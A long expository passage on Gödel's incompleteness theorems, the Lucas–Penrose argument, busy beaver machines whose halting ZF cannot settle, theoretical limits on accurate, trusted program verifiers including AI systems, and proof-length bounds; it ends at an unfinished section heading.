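This shows that self-trust is not always contradictory, but the example works only because the oracle is not a program. If F is a program's output, Con(F) is the statement that a particular computation, the contradiction searcher, never halts. A consistent F cannot prove this, even under Penrose's restriction. Penrose would say that mathematicians trust their methods of proof, since the point of a proof is to produce belief, but this trust is general. Putnam, criticising Lucas, distinguishes the everyday statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent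 from the enormously complicated mathematical statement we would get by formalising those methods.

Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The "I am F" argument seems to use notions of truth and knowability that apply to all sentences, including sentences about truth and knowability, and such notions are inconsistent. If we restrict them in one of the usual ways, the argument either fails or needs further assumptions. Savelyev's simpler worry is that a computer given the text of F could carry out each step of Penrose's reasoning, so it is hard to see how that reasoning could prove that whoever carries it out is not a computer.

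Feferman, one of the critics, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians do not find proofs by searching through all possible proofs. But he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this view.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. A Diophantine problem is about whole-number solutions of equations, and mathematicians later showed that every question about whether a program halts can be put in this form.

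Suppose that some consistent F proves exactly those statements of arithmetic that people could ever establish. Then F's own Z never halts, but nobody could ever establish this. So either there is no such F, or there is a truth about a program that people can never prove. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), there is a consensus that Gödel's argument for this disjunction is definitive, but no compelling evidence for or against either half. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that there are no absolutely unsolvable problems, but he admitted that he had no convincing argument for this.

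The disjunction also depends on what it means for a mind to be a machine. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought the meaning far from obvious and pointed out that calling a mind a machine leaves open how the machine would represent it. No actual person could prove infinitely many theorems, so Gödel must have meant an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and no lasting errors.

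Savelyev warns that the idealisation can introduce abilities that no machine has. For example, a program could take any other program, answer "it never halts", and then run that program in the background, changing its answer to "it halts" if the run ends. Its final answer is always correct, even though no program can decide halting. Given Z, it immediately answers "Z never halts", and if F is consistent it never changes this answer, but nobody can ever tell from its behaviour that the answer is final.

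## How small can a program be whose halting set theory cannot settle?

ZF can settle whether any Turing machine with up to five states halts. In October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov presented a machine with 215 states that never halts if ZF is consistent, although ZF then cannot prove this. The smallest machine of this kind has between 6 and 215 states. (All the machines in this section use two symbols and start on a blank tape, unless the text says otherwise.)

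### The busy beaver function

Only finitely many machines have n states, so one of those that halt must run the longest. The number of steps it takes is BB(n), the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó defined in 1962. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

Anyone who knows BB(n) can find out whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

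A similar argument shows that ZF cannot prove all the values. Let M be an n-state contradiction searcher for ZF, and suppose ZF proves BB(n) = k for some explicit number k. If ZF is consistent, M is still running after k steps, and listing those steps gives a proof of this in ZF. ZF then also proves that M never halts, and hence that ZF is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF can't prove that. So although BB(n) is a definite whole number, ZF can't prove which one it is, and the same argument shows that ZF can't prove an upper bound on it either.

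BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* uses N_ZF for the smallest number of states n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n). ZF cannot prove the value for any larger n either, because the value for n + 1 states would also settle every n-state machine, which we can pad with an unused state. N_ZF is also the number of states in the smallest machine that never halts but that ZF cannot prove never halts. If ZF could settle whether each n-state machine halts, we could compare the runs of those that do and so prove the value of BB(n) in ZF.

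BusyBeaverWiki reports an observation that Aaronson credits to Oscar Cunningham: if an n-state machine halts exactly when a system is inconsistent, then adding the true value of BB(n) to PA as an axiom lets PA prove that system consistent. With the value of BB(215), PA could prove that ZF is consistent.

Counting a Turing machine's states also gives a fair measure of how complicated a program has to be before ZF can't settle whether it halts. The length of a program in an ordinary language depends on which commands the language provides. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* illustrates this with an imaginary language that has "test the consistency of ZFC" as a single command. A Turing machine has no such commands, and if it starts on a blank tape, no part of the program can be hidden in its input.

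### Choosing what to search for

We could build Z itself, but it has to reconstruct its own text and write down a long sentence about itself, which takes extra states. A contradiction searcher can look for something as short as 0 = 1, and ZF proves that it halts if and only if the Z for ZF does. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* compares several such machines and notes that the simpler the formula they look for, the more advanced the theorem we need to show that they work. Builders prefer the simple formula because the theorem adds no states to the machine.

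The argument for N_ZF requires ZF to *prove* that the machine halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent. It isn't enough for this equivalence to be true. If ZF is consistent, the equivalence is also true of a one-state machine that moves right forever, because both sides are false. But ZF can prove that this machine never halts, so the machine gives no information about N_ZF.

The machine also has to contain a description of the axioms, and builders save states by leaving some out. Several of them search ZF without the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves and similar loops. Ligocki and House, two busy beaver researchers, answered questions about these machines, and House explained why a contradiction searcher for the smaller system still works for ZF:

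1. Within the smaller system, define the well-founded sets, which are those built up in stages from the empty set.
2. Translate every sentence S into a sentence S*, which restricts S to well-founded sets.
3. For every axiom A of ZF, including regularity, the smaller system proves A*.
4. Given a ZF-proof of a contradiction, translate each line and insert the proofs of the translated axioms. This gives a proof of a contradiction in the smaller system.

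So if ZF is inconsistent, the smaller system is too. The converse is immediate, because every proof in the smaller system is also a proof in ZF. Logicians call two such systems equiconsistent. The same method removes the axiom of choice, using Gödel's constructible universe, a collection of sets in which choice holds, instead of the well-founded sets. PRA is strong enough for the whole argument, so ZF can carry it out too. A single machine therefore works for ZF without regularity, for ZF and for ZFC. (By a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield, ZF and ZFC also prove exactly the same statements of the form "M never halts", so N_ZF = N_ZFC.)

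Not every axiom can be dropped. A contributor to BusyBeaverWiki's *Talk:Logical independence* considered dropping extensionality, the axiom that sets with the same members are equal. But ZF without extensionality is only equiconsistent with Zermelo's older set theory, which lacks Replacement. ZF proves that Zermelo's theory is consistent, so it could also prove that the resulting machine never halts. The contributor suggested that a different version of Replacement might restore the lost strength.

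Builders can also replace the axioms. The 230-state machine, from October 2026, searches a theory equiconsistent with ZFC. This theory seems to have just one axiom schema, judging by theHigherGeometer's (2026) description on the social network Mathstodon. A schema is a template that gives an axiom for each formula, like induction in PA. ZF needs several separate axioms as well as its schemas, and a machine must be able to produce or recognise each of them, whereas a single schema needs only one routine.

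### From program to state table

Researchers compile machines with hundreds of states from higher-level programs instead of writing out the states by hand. Yedidia and Aaronson wrote their program in Laconic, a language they designed to resemble ordinary programming languages. A compiler translates it into a lower-level language, TMD, which describes a machine with one tape for each variable. For example, the Laconic command `a=b*c` becomes an instruction to multiply the numbers on tapes b and c and put the result on tape a. A second compiler turns the TMD program into a state table for a machine with one tape and two symbols.

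The obvious way to do this last step is to replace every TMD instruction with a group of states. That produced a machine of 340,943 states, which Yedidia's 2015 thesis gave as the first explicit upper bound. The groups are similar, so most of these states repeat the same work. Yedidia and Aaronson avoided the repetition by having the machine first print the TMD program onto its tape as a string of bits and then run it with an interpreter. The interpreter takes 3,860 states, but the machine contains only one copy of it, and the total fell to 7,910 states.

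They also found a way to print the bits with fewer states. If each state prints one bit and passes control to the next state, it only ever scans a blank, so half of its table goes unused. The unused entry can point to any state in the machine, so the choice of that state can encode several bits. To recover them, the machine runs through these states on a tape prepared so that it follows the otherwise unused entry of the state being read. The number of marks this leaves on the tape shows where the entry pointed.

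Stefan O'Rear later replaced Laconic with a language called NQL, for "Not Quite Laconic", and Andrew Wade built another compiler.

### The records

| States | Date | Builder | Method | Rocq proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340,943 | 2015 | Adam Yedidia | Friedman's statement, compiled directly into states | no |
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | Friedman's statement, with an interpreter | no |
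| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | contradiction search, NQL | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | O'Rear | contradiction search, NQL | no |
| 745 | 2023 | Johannes Riebel | O'Rear's machine, modified | no |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | contradiction search, NQL | no |
| 588, then 549 | July 2025 | Andrew Wade | contradiction search, NQL | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Wade | contradiction search | no |
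| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | announced on Discord | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Ketchersid formalised it with Claude | yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | one axiom schema, formalised with GPT and Claude | yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | formalised with Claude | yes |

The first two machines search for a counterexample to a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, not for a contradiction. The statement is about infinite graphs whose vertices are finite sets of fractions, and according to Friedman, it is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, a system stronger than ZFC. Yedidia and Aaronson chose it because they expected a program that handles ZFC's axioms and rules of logic to need a huge number of states. Both bounds depend on the equivalence, but Friedman hasn't published a proof of it. To show that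 the machines never halt, one must also assume that SRP is consistent, which is a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC.

O'Rear's direct search avoided both problems and was also smaller. In *Three announcements*, Aaronson expected it to give a machine with 6,000 to 7,000 states, but O'Rear got it down to 748 within the month.

Mistakes in these machines are hard to detect. If a bug makes a searcher skip valid proofs, the searcher may run forever for a trivial reason, and ZF might be able to prove that it does. Running it wouldn't reveal the bug, since everyone expects a correct searcher to run forever too. Ligocki accepted the 432-state bound, but noted that all the results up to then could contain minor bugs and that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to verify them formally. The three latest records have proofs that the proof-checking program Rocq can verify.

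In September 2026, theHigherGeometer suggested that AI companies spend heavily on shrinking the machine, and asked whether this might give their bots "an existential crisis". The record had stood at 432 states for a year. In October it fell four times in ten days, to about half that size. AI helped find the 254-state and 230-state machines, but for the 215-state machine, BusyBeaverWiki mentions AI only in connection with the formal proof.

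### The bound for PA

N_PA is the corresponding threshold for Peano arithmetic. It can't be larger than N_ZF, because ZF proves everything about programs that PA proves. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 372-state machine for PA by replacing the axioms in Wade's 432-state machine with a single schema about sets, from which one can recover PA. The 335-state machine for ZF made this record obsolete in October, and ten days later the bound for PA was down to 215 as well.

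A smaller machine followed on 16 November 2026. According to theHigherGeometer, the user svennik-alt-account used ChatGPT to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is an alternative set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. The result comes with a Lean proof that New Foundations has the same strength as a better understood variant that has an axiom of infinity and allows objects that have no members but aren't the empty set. The idea for this proof came from GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into Lean code.

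That strength lies between PA and ZF. New Foundations is strong enough to recover PA, so if PA proved that the 192-state machine never halts, it would also prove its own consistency. The machine therefore gives N_PA ≤ 192. It doesn't lower the bound for ZF, because ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent and hence that this machine never halts.

A machine's size is a poor guide to the strength of its system. House also built a machine for ZFC with an added axiom about very large infinite sets, a system far stronger than ZFC alone. That machine has 493 states, only 61 more than the ZF machine he started from. The size depends on how briefly one can describe the system's axioms, or those of an equiconsistent system, and people keep finding shorter descriptions.

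### Independent or merely unsolved?

People's failure to settle a machine is not evidence that ZF can't settle it. The value of BB(5) was unknown for decades but now has a computer-checked proof, which gives the lower bound N_ZF ≥ 6. The proof is in Rocq, whose logic is stronger than ZF, but BusyBeaverWiki notes that it uses no techniques ZF couldn't formalise.

BB(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research report, counted 1,214 unsolved six-state machines in February 2026, and by September AI solvers were helping to settle them faster. One of the hardest is Antihydra, discovered in June 2024. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down:

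8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, …

Antihydra halts if the odd numbers in this sequence ever become more than twice as numerous as the even ones. If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the odd ones would soon fall so far short of that ratio that they would almost certainly never reach it. So Antihydra probably runs forever, but nobody has proved it. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding BB(6) requires solving this problem, which resembles the Collatz conjecture about another simple rule for generating numbers.

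Nobody has shown that Antihydra's halting is independent of ZF either. The contradiction searchers are hard to settle because their builders tied halting to the consistency of a theory, but Antihydra has no known connection to the consistency of any theory. ZF, if consistent, also can't prove that a statement is independent of ZF. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that ZF fails to prove one would also prove that ZF is consistent.

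The Riemann hypothesis was a famous open question that turned out to have an answer. It concerns the zeros of a certain function and implies that the prime numbers are spread out very evenly. Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine with 5,372 states that tests an equivalent inequality for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halts if it ever fails. For a decade, nobody knew whether this machine halts. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had obtained with Anthropic's models. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code.

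The machine therefore never halts. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Strictly speaking, this proves that the machine never halts in Lean's system, which is stronger than ZFC. ZFC can prove it too if the proof doesn't depend on that extra strength.

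A large machine can be easier to settle than a small one. The Riemann machine is 25 times the size of the 215-state machine, but ZF may still be able to settle it. N_ZF is only the smallest number of states at which ZF fails to settle some machine. Yedidia and Aaronson remark that once somebody has proved a statement of this kind, a single state is enough to represent it, since any machine that runs forever will do. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, a one-state machine could represent it too.

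### How low could the bound go?

Aaronson conjectured in a 2020 survey that N_ZF ≤ 20 and N_PA ≤ 10. In 2025, after researchers found that BB(6) is far larger than anyone had known, he wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether to conjecture that ZFC already fails at 7, 8 or 9 states. When asked why, he said he had no idea, but that it seemed he should lower his guess for where independence begins, whatever it had been. A commenter suggested that the new bound makes it more plausible that ZF can't settle whether some very small machines halt, because it shows that such machines can behave in extremely complicated ways. This is suggestive, but the six-state machine behind the new bound halts, so ZF can prove that it does.

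Proving that N_ZF is as low as 20 would probably require a different method, because a 20-state machine has very little room to describe ZF's axioms and rules. Yedidia and Aaronson thought that statements like Friedman's were the most plausible way to go further once machines that spell out the axioms can't be made any smaller. A tiny machine would have to be able to test such a statement, and somebody would have to prove that the statement implies the consistency of ZF. Raising the lower bound from 6 to 7 is also hard, because it would require proving the value of BB(6), and therefore solving Antihydra.

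## What can a verifier not say about a program built to contradict it?

Z's behavior depends on the result of a proof search. A program's behavior can also depend on the answer of any verifier A. A verifier is a program that reads another program and certifies that it has some property, denies that it does, or abstains. A might be a simple check of the program's text or a large AI system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, use programs that depend on a verifier's answer to argue that if an AI system never makes a false claim and people trust it, then it fails on some problems that people can easily solve.

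### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The argument depends on three strict definitions. The first version of the paper, from September 2025, used "safe" for accurate systems and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for human-level reasoning systems.

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| accurate | every answer the system gives is correct, but it may abstain on any problem |
| trusted | some group of people assume that the system is accurate |
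| human-level reasoning | if a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also solves it with some probability above zero |

A verifier that always answers "don't know" is accurate. People may distrust an accurate system because they can't establish that it is accurate, and they may trust one that makes mistakes, whether their trust comes from a proof or from testing.

The third definition is lenient enough that a system can satisfy it by answering yes-or-no questions with a coin toss, because the system has some chance of getting each one right. But the definition is also very demanding, since a system fails it if people can solve even one problem that the system never solves.

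Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three properties. Their first example is deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning it halts on every input.

### A program that does the opposite

Suppose that A always finishes, and always gives the same answer to the same question. The following program, K, asks A about itself:

```
program K:
    me = the text of this program
    if A(me) = "well-behaved":  loop forever
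    otherwise:                  return
```

K takes no notice of its input, so it is well-behaved if it halts at all. A has three possible answers:

| A's answer about K | What K does | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|
| well-behaved | loops forever | no |
| not well-behaved | returns | no |
| don't know | returns | A makes no claim |

An accurate A therefore abstains, and K returns. So K is well-behaved, but A cannot say so.

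Strachey (1965) published nearly the same program in a letter to a computing journal. His version didn't allow the answer "don't know", so it proved that no program can decide whether every program halts. When that answer is allowed, there is no contradiction, and accurate verifiers exist, but they can't determine whether K halts.

A can't find the answer by running K, because K starts by running A on K. If A ran K to the end, it would get stuck like Turing's machine H, so it must stop the run early and output an answer before reaching K's outcome. Somebody outside A can wait for that answer and then watch what K does.

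### A must abstain, but the statement is provable

K halts, so by Σ1-completeness F proves that it does, even if F is as weak as Robinson arithmetic. The statement "K halts" is therefore not independent of F.

To see how A can miss this proof, suppose that A is a language model combined with a proof checker for a sound F. The model generates candidate proofs that K is well-behaved or that it isn't, the checker tests them, and A answers "don't know" after a fixed number of failures. (We fix the model's random choices in advance, so that A always gives the same answer to the same question.) Kang and Kim (2026) prove in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that if such a system concluded after its last failure that no proof exists, it would be wrong in infinitely many cases, however good the model is. A avoids these errors because it answers "don't know" instead.

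F contains a proof that K halts, and the checker would accept it, but the model never produces it within the allowed number of attempts. If it did, A would output "well-behaved" and K would loop, so F would have proved something false. A's failure on K therefore doesn't mean that F lacks a proof, whereas for Z, F has none.

We can combine the two cases by reversing K's reaction. Let N be a program that halts if A answers "N never halts" and loops forever otherwise. If A searches through all F-proofs without giving up, N is just Z, and F cannot prove that it never halts. If A gives up, N enters its loop, and F can prove that N never halts, as it could for a Rosser machine that had entered its loop. So whether F can prove that N never halts depends on whether A stops searching.

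The same argument applies to verifiers that accept evidence. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers verifiers that receive a program together with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that the program never performs some forbidden operation. Checking one certificate always finishes, but there are infinitely many possible certificates. The program q goes through all of them and performs the forbidden operation if the verifier accepts one for q. A verifier that accepts certificates only for safe programs therefore can't accept one for q, so q searches forever and is safe, but has no certificate that the verifier accepts. If the certificates are F-proofs, q is Z with the forbidden operation in place of halting.

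Pérez-Acle built such a program, q, for each of four simple verifiers with texts of 64 to 409 characters. One verifier certified any program whose text did not contain the forbidden operation. Each q was only 938 to 949 characters longer than its verifier, and the verifier did not certify it.

### The version that reads a trace

K is not enough if A might run forever, because A might never finish on K, and then K would never halt either. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this problem with a program G that doesn't run A. G takes as input a program P and a trace T, a step-by-step record of A's run on P.

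```
program G, on input (P, T):
    if T is not a correct trace of A reading P:
        return 0
    if T ends in "well-behaved" and P accepts inputs like (P, T):
        run P on (P, T) and return a different output
    otherwise:
        return 0
```

If A is accurate, G halts on every input. Checking a finished trace takes finitely many steps, and G runs P only if the trace shows that A has certified P as well-behaved. Since A is accurate, that run also halts.

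But an accurate A can never certify G. If it did, there would be a trace T of A reading G that ends in "well-behaved". On input (G, T), G would run itself on that same input and return an output different from the result. Since G halts on every input, it would have to return two different outputs on the same input, which is impossible.

This second step needs the assumption that A is accurate, which Panigrahy and Sharan do not make. A verifier that labels every program well-behaved also labels G well-behaved, but this creates no contradiction, because G on input (G, T) calls itself forever and never returns.

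Because the argument uses traces, it also applies to verifiers that make random choices. If an accurate A had any chance of certifying G, some possible run would output "well-behaved", and the trace of that run would lead to the same contradiction. So the probability that an accurate A certifies G is zero.

We can settle whether K halts by running it, but G has infinitely many inputs, and each run tests only one. "G is well-behaved" says that whenever A certifies a program P, P halts on the input made of P and the trace. This must hold for A to be accurate. If A goes through all the proofs of a sound F, "G is well-behaved" is therefore true but independent of F. Unlike with K, A abstains here on a statement that F can't prove.

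Halting on every input is a harder property to certify than never halting. Pérez-Acle shows that no system of checkable certificates can cover all the programs that have this property, or all those that lack it. For any machine M, consider two programs:

- On input n, the first runs M for n steps. It loops forever if M has halted by then, and returns otherwise. It halts on every input if and only if M never halts.
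- The second takes no notice of its input, runs M, and returns when M halts. It fails to halt if and only if M never halts.

A complete set of certificates for either side would give us a certificate for every machine that never halts, which would make halting decidable.

### Plans, networks and harmful states

In a planning problem, the task is to find moves that lead from a start state to a goal, or to show that there are none. Panigrahy and Sharan turn the question of whether a program halts into such a problem. The program's configurations become the states, each step becomes a move, and the goal is to reach a halted configuration. For N, the resulting problem has no solution if A is accurate, but A can't report this. They also give a problem that has a solution A can't find, but for this they need to assume that A always finishes.

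The next task is to decide whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The network is finite but can be far larger than the short program that describes it. For every size T, there is a network with no such path for which an accurate, deterministic A answers "don't know" if it runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed constant. People who trust A have a short proof that there is no path.

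The method also works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never entering a harmful state. We write a program that runs A on itself to check for the property. If A outputs yes, the program then behaves like one that lacks the property, and otherwise it behaves like one that has it. A must always finish, and running A must not by itself affect whether the program has the property. For example, if A entered a harmful state while running, every program that runs A would enter one too.

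### Verifiers that give probabilities

To cover the case where A is uncertain, Panigrahy and Sharan replace accuracy with a condition they call calibration. If A answers "halts" with probability p > 0 for a program, the probability that the program halts must be within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for the answer "does not halt" and the probability that the program doesn't halt. If A always abstains on a program, the condition requires nothing.

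They prove that if A is calibrated and always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which A abstains with probability 1.

The program runs A on the program's own text many times to test whether A answers "halts" with probability above or below 1/2. If the test finds that the probability is above 1/2, the program loops forever, and if below, it halts. When the probability differs from 1/2, the test gives the right result with probability at least 0.99. When it is exactly 1/2, the test reaches a result with probability at most 0.1.

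| Probability p that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration requires of it |
|---|---|---|
| more than 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | at least 0.25 |
| between 0 and 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | nothing |

Only the last row is possible, so A never answers "halts", although the program almost certainly halts. Because the definition allows an error of 0.25, A could still answer "does not halt" a quarter of the time, so the proof doesn't quite show that A always abstains.

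The definition of calibration here applies to each program separately. Usually, a forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability happen. A forecaster who is calibrated in that usual sense could still be wrong about this one program.

### Can people do something that the verifier cannot?

Under the theorem, accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning are incompatible, but accuracy and trust hardly matter for K. If A is deterministic and always finishes, it never gives the right answer about K, whether or not it is accurate. Anyone can find that answer by running K, even if they don't trust A. Trusting A only lets them skip running it, because they can argue that an accurate A will abstain and that K will then return.

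Proving that G is well-behaved requires assuming that A is accurate. But "G is well-behaved" is part of the claim that A is accurate, so people who make this assumption have already assumed most of what they go on to prove. If A is inaccurate, the conclusion can be false. For example, people who trust a verifier that certifies every program can "prove" in this way that G is well-behaved when it isn't.

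Without trusting A, people can prove only that if A is accurate, then G is well-behaved. A formal system can prove this too. People then conclude that G is well-behaved because they believe A is accurate, as in the Lucas–Penrose argument. Panigrahy and Sharan say their goal differs from that of Lucas and Penrose because they don't claim that people can outdo every AI system. They compare people only with systems that are accurate and trusted.

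A may be unable to drop the condition that it is accurate. If A searches all the proofs of F, the statement that A is accurate implies Con(F), which a consistent F can't prove. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that Con(F) demands more than consistency requires, that PA can verify its own consistency in a weaker sense, and that logic therefore doesn't prevent AI systems from verifying themselves. But even if A could establish its own accuracy, it could not certify K, because K would loop if A answered "well-behaved", making the answer false.

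A different verifier doesn't have this problem, because K is built to contradict only A. A verifier B could run A on K, find that A abstains, and correctly answer that K is well-behaved. B could even be a copy of A with one extra line that recognises the text of K and gives the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that any improved system faces a new program built against it, just as adding "Z never halts" to F gives a system with its own Z. Each accurate verifier therefore fails on some program, but it doesn't follow that any single program defeats them all.

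Panigrahy and Sharan also acknowledge that their results are about the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which consult the system about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general. Undecidability alone implies that an accurate verifier leaves infinitely many programs unsettled, but people may be unable to settle those either. Self-reference provides an example that people can settle but the verifier cannot. Such examples seem to be rare among short programs. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, using methods that never certify anything false, and settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases.

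The construction also works on people. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will halt. It loops forever if she types "yes" and halts if she types anything else. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't type "yes", so she types "don't know" and the program halts. Her colleague Bob, who trusts her, could have predicted this. By the definitions above, Alice is accurate and trusted but not a human-level reasoner. She may even know that the program will halt, since she knows what she is about to type, but typing "yes" would make that answer false.

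## What is left of the result when time and proof length are limited?

Z runs forever because its search has no limit. Real verifiers stop after a fixed time or number of attempts. If we put such a limit on Z, F can prove what the limited program does, but only with a proof longer than the limit.

### Z with a limit on proof length

For any number n, let Z_n be this program:

```
program Z_n:
    me = the text of this program
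    target = the F-sentence "the program me never outputs 1"
    for each string p of at most n symbols:
        if p is a proof in F and its last line is target:
            output 1 and halt
    output 0 and halt
```

Z_n always halts, because there are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols.

As with Z, if F had a proof of the target in at most n symbols, Z_n would find it and F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no such proof, and Z_n outputs 0.

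Z_n's run ends, unlike Z's, so F can prove "Z_n outputs 0" by writing out the run. A program that halts with output 0 never outputs 1, so "Z_n never outputs 1" is also a theorem of F. However, every proof of that theorem has more than n symbols.

For small n this is trivial, because a proof must end with the target statement, which may itself have more than n symbols. But the target statement grows slowly as n increases. Raising n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds only three digits to the program's text.

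A more generous limit that depends on the sentence doesn't solve the problem. *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* shows that if a program can compute the limit using only loops whose length is fixed in advance, some provable sentence has no proof within that limit. Otherwise a search up to the limit would decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that.

The failure of a search can also be hard to prove. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that a formal system can always prove that a particular limited search failed, but that the proof may exceed the limit. This happens with Z_n. A few more lines would turn a proof that its search fails into a proof of the target, so the proof of failure can't be much shorter than n symbols.

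### How long is the shortest proof?

If F proves the target by writing out the run, the proof has to deal with every string. With an alphabet of 64 symbols and n = 100, there are

64 + 64² + … + 64¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸⁰

strings. A limit of 100 symbols is too small for any realistic target, and each additional symbol multiplies the number of strings by about 64.

There are much shorter proofs, which use the finite consistency statement Con_F(n): "no F-proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Suppose Z_n did find a proof p of its target. F could then prove "Z_n outputs 1" without writing out the whole run. It would be enough to verify that p is a proof of the target and add a general argument that Z_n outputs 1 whenever such a proof exists. Combined with p, this gives a contradiction of at most n^c symbols, where c is a fixed number. F can carry out this reasoning briefly, so it has a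 short proof of

Con_F(n^c) → "Z_n never outputs 1".

Since the target has no proof of n symbols or fewer, Con_F(n^c) can't have a proof much shorter than n symbols. With m = n^c, this means a proof of Con_F(m) needs at least about m^(1/c) symbols.

Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound of this form in 1979. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, states it for every consistent F that contains a certain weak arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise quickly. For each such F there is an ε > 0 such that every F-proof of Con_F(n) has at least n^ε symbols. The proof of this bound uses a sentence that, like Z_n's target, amounts to "I do not have a proof of length at most n". A proof of Z_n's target must have more than n symbols, but the bound doesn't imply the same for Con_F(n), because ε may be less than 1.

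Friedman also asked whether F has proofs of Con_F(n) of polynomial length, meaning at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. Pudlák proved in 1986 that it does if F has finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences of its objects, although one might expect otherwise by analogy with Gödel's second theorem. His result also covers PA and ZF, which have infinitely many axioms.

The proof adapts the obvious argument for consistency, that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. F can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for those in a proof of n symbols, because their complexity is limited. As Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* explains, F then proves that every axiom up to this complexity is true and that the rules preserve truth. It follows, for proofs of length 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, no proof of up to n symbols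 ends in it. Each part of this argument has polynomial length.

The bounds are closer together if F's rules let us name an object once we have proved that it exists. Then, for systems with finitely many axioms, the shortest proof of Con_F(n) has at least about n/(log n)² symbols and at most a constant times n. These formulas do not give the constants. *Goedel's Second*, a mailing-list post that returns to the 1979 manuscript, calls the situation "rather unclear" on hard numbers for systems close to mathematical practice.

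We also don't need to assume that F is consistent. Z_n outputs 0 as long as F has no contradiction of at most n^c symbols, and some inconsistent systems meet this condition for every n of practical size. *The Lengths of Proofs* gives an example that goes back to Rohit Parikh. It adds the word "small" to PA, with three axioms: 0 is small; if x is small, so is x + 1; and N is not small. Here N is a tower of 2¹⁰⁰ twos, each the exponent of the one below, and PA's induction doesn't apply to the new word. The system is inconsistent, because we can prove that 1 is small, then 2, and so on up to N. But even the shortest contradiction has on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is too long to write down. The unlimited Z for this system does halt, but too late for anyone to observe.

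### One more axiom makes the proof short

F with the added axiom Con(F) proves, in one general argument, that no Z_n ever outputs 1. To get the statement for a particular n, we only have to substitute that number.

| Sentence | Shortest proof in F (PA or ZF) | Shortest proof in F + Con(F) |
|---|---|---|
| "Z_n never outputs 1" | more than n symbols, at most polynomial in n | depends on the number of digits of n |
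| Con_F(n) | at least n^ε symbols, at most polynomial in n | depends on the number of digits of n |

For example, let n be 10¹⁰⁰. F proves that Z_n never outputs 1, but every proof has more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With the extra axiom, a proof needs only the general argument and the 101-digit number n. In practice, the sentence is as unprovable in F as "Z never halts", although it isn't independent of F.

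F also has a short proof that the long proof of Z_n's target, φ, exists. If F is inconsistent, it proves everything, including φ. Otherwise Z_n outputs 0, and writing out its run gives a proof of φ. F therefore has a short proof of Prov(φ) but no short proof of Prov(φ) → φ, since the two together would give a short proof of φ. In this case, a proof of the implication must be nearly as long as a direct proof of φ.

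Gödel found in 1936 that a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. According to *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021), Gödel was the first to study the lengths of proofs, though he devoted only one short paper to them.

### A limit on running time

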